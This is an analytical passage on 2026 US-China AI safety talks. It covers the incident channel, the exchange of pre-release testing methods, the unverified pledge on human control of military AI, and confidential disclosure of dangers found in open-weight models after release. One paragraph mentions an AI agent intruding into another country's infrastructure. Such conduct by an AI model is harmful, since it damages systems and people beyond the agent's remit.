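The US and Chinese governments could exchange information that their companies won't publish. They agreed to new talks on AI safety at a Beijing summit in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry says the first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), although many accounts say the dialogue starts in November. At a summit in Washington later in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

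United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. No public account of that session seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether it took place. There is also no sign that officials have exchanged test results for any model.

Before the November meetings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reports. This exchange would cover testing methods rather than results, but it would still be useful because a Chinese company could adopt a better test for biological misuse without revealing its score to Washington.

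Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on requirements, each could tell the other that a model had met them without sharing the underlying data, but the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

A recent promise on military AI shows how difficult that could be. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither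 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Each country may keep the promise without the other being able to tell.

Mistrust also affects what officials are willing to share. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight is a sensible reason for Washington to take part, so it is equally sensible for Beijing to say as little as possible.

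Private reporting might help foreigners most through the incident channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Chinese companies already have to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, so Beijing might have an explanation to pass on. But the investor Stephen Wu notes that much depends on how the agreement defines an "incident" and who answers at each end. A worrying result from a pre-release test would probably not count as an incident.

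### Dangers found after an open release

Keeping a safety fix secret limits its benefit more once a company has released the model's weights. An undisclosed fix to a hosted model still makes every user safer, but an undisclosed fix to an open-weight model protects only the company's own service and its later models.

Suppose Alibaba discovered, six months after releasing a Qwen model, that a simple modification made it give useful instructions for producing a toxin. Keeping the finding private would do nothing about the risk from existing copies or from models that others had built from them. Alibaba could reduce that risk only by telling someone. Hosting sites could then remove the weights to make them harder to find, chemical suppliers could watch for suspicious orders, and governments could prepare a response.

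Announcing the problem publicly would also tell attackers which model to download. Researchers often wait to publish a software flaw until the maker has repaired it, but no repair will reach every downloaded copy of a model. Alibaba would do better to warn suppliers, hosting sites and several governments in confidence first. It could then publish a general warning that leaves out the method.

Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change how Beijing manages open-weight releases, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Private warnings from developers could give officials a reason to act before such an incident. These warnings would be most useful before release, when a company can still withhold the weights. At that stage, an auditor could also inspect the internal risk record that DeepSeek's December policy requires for some models, and a bad finding could stop the release.
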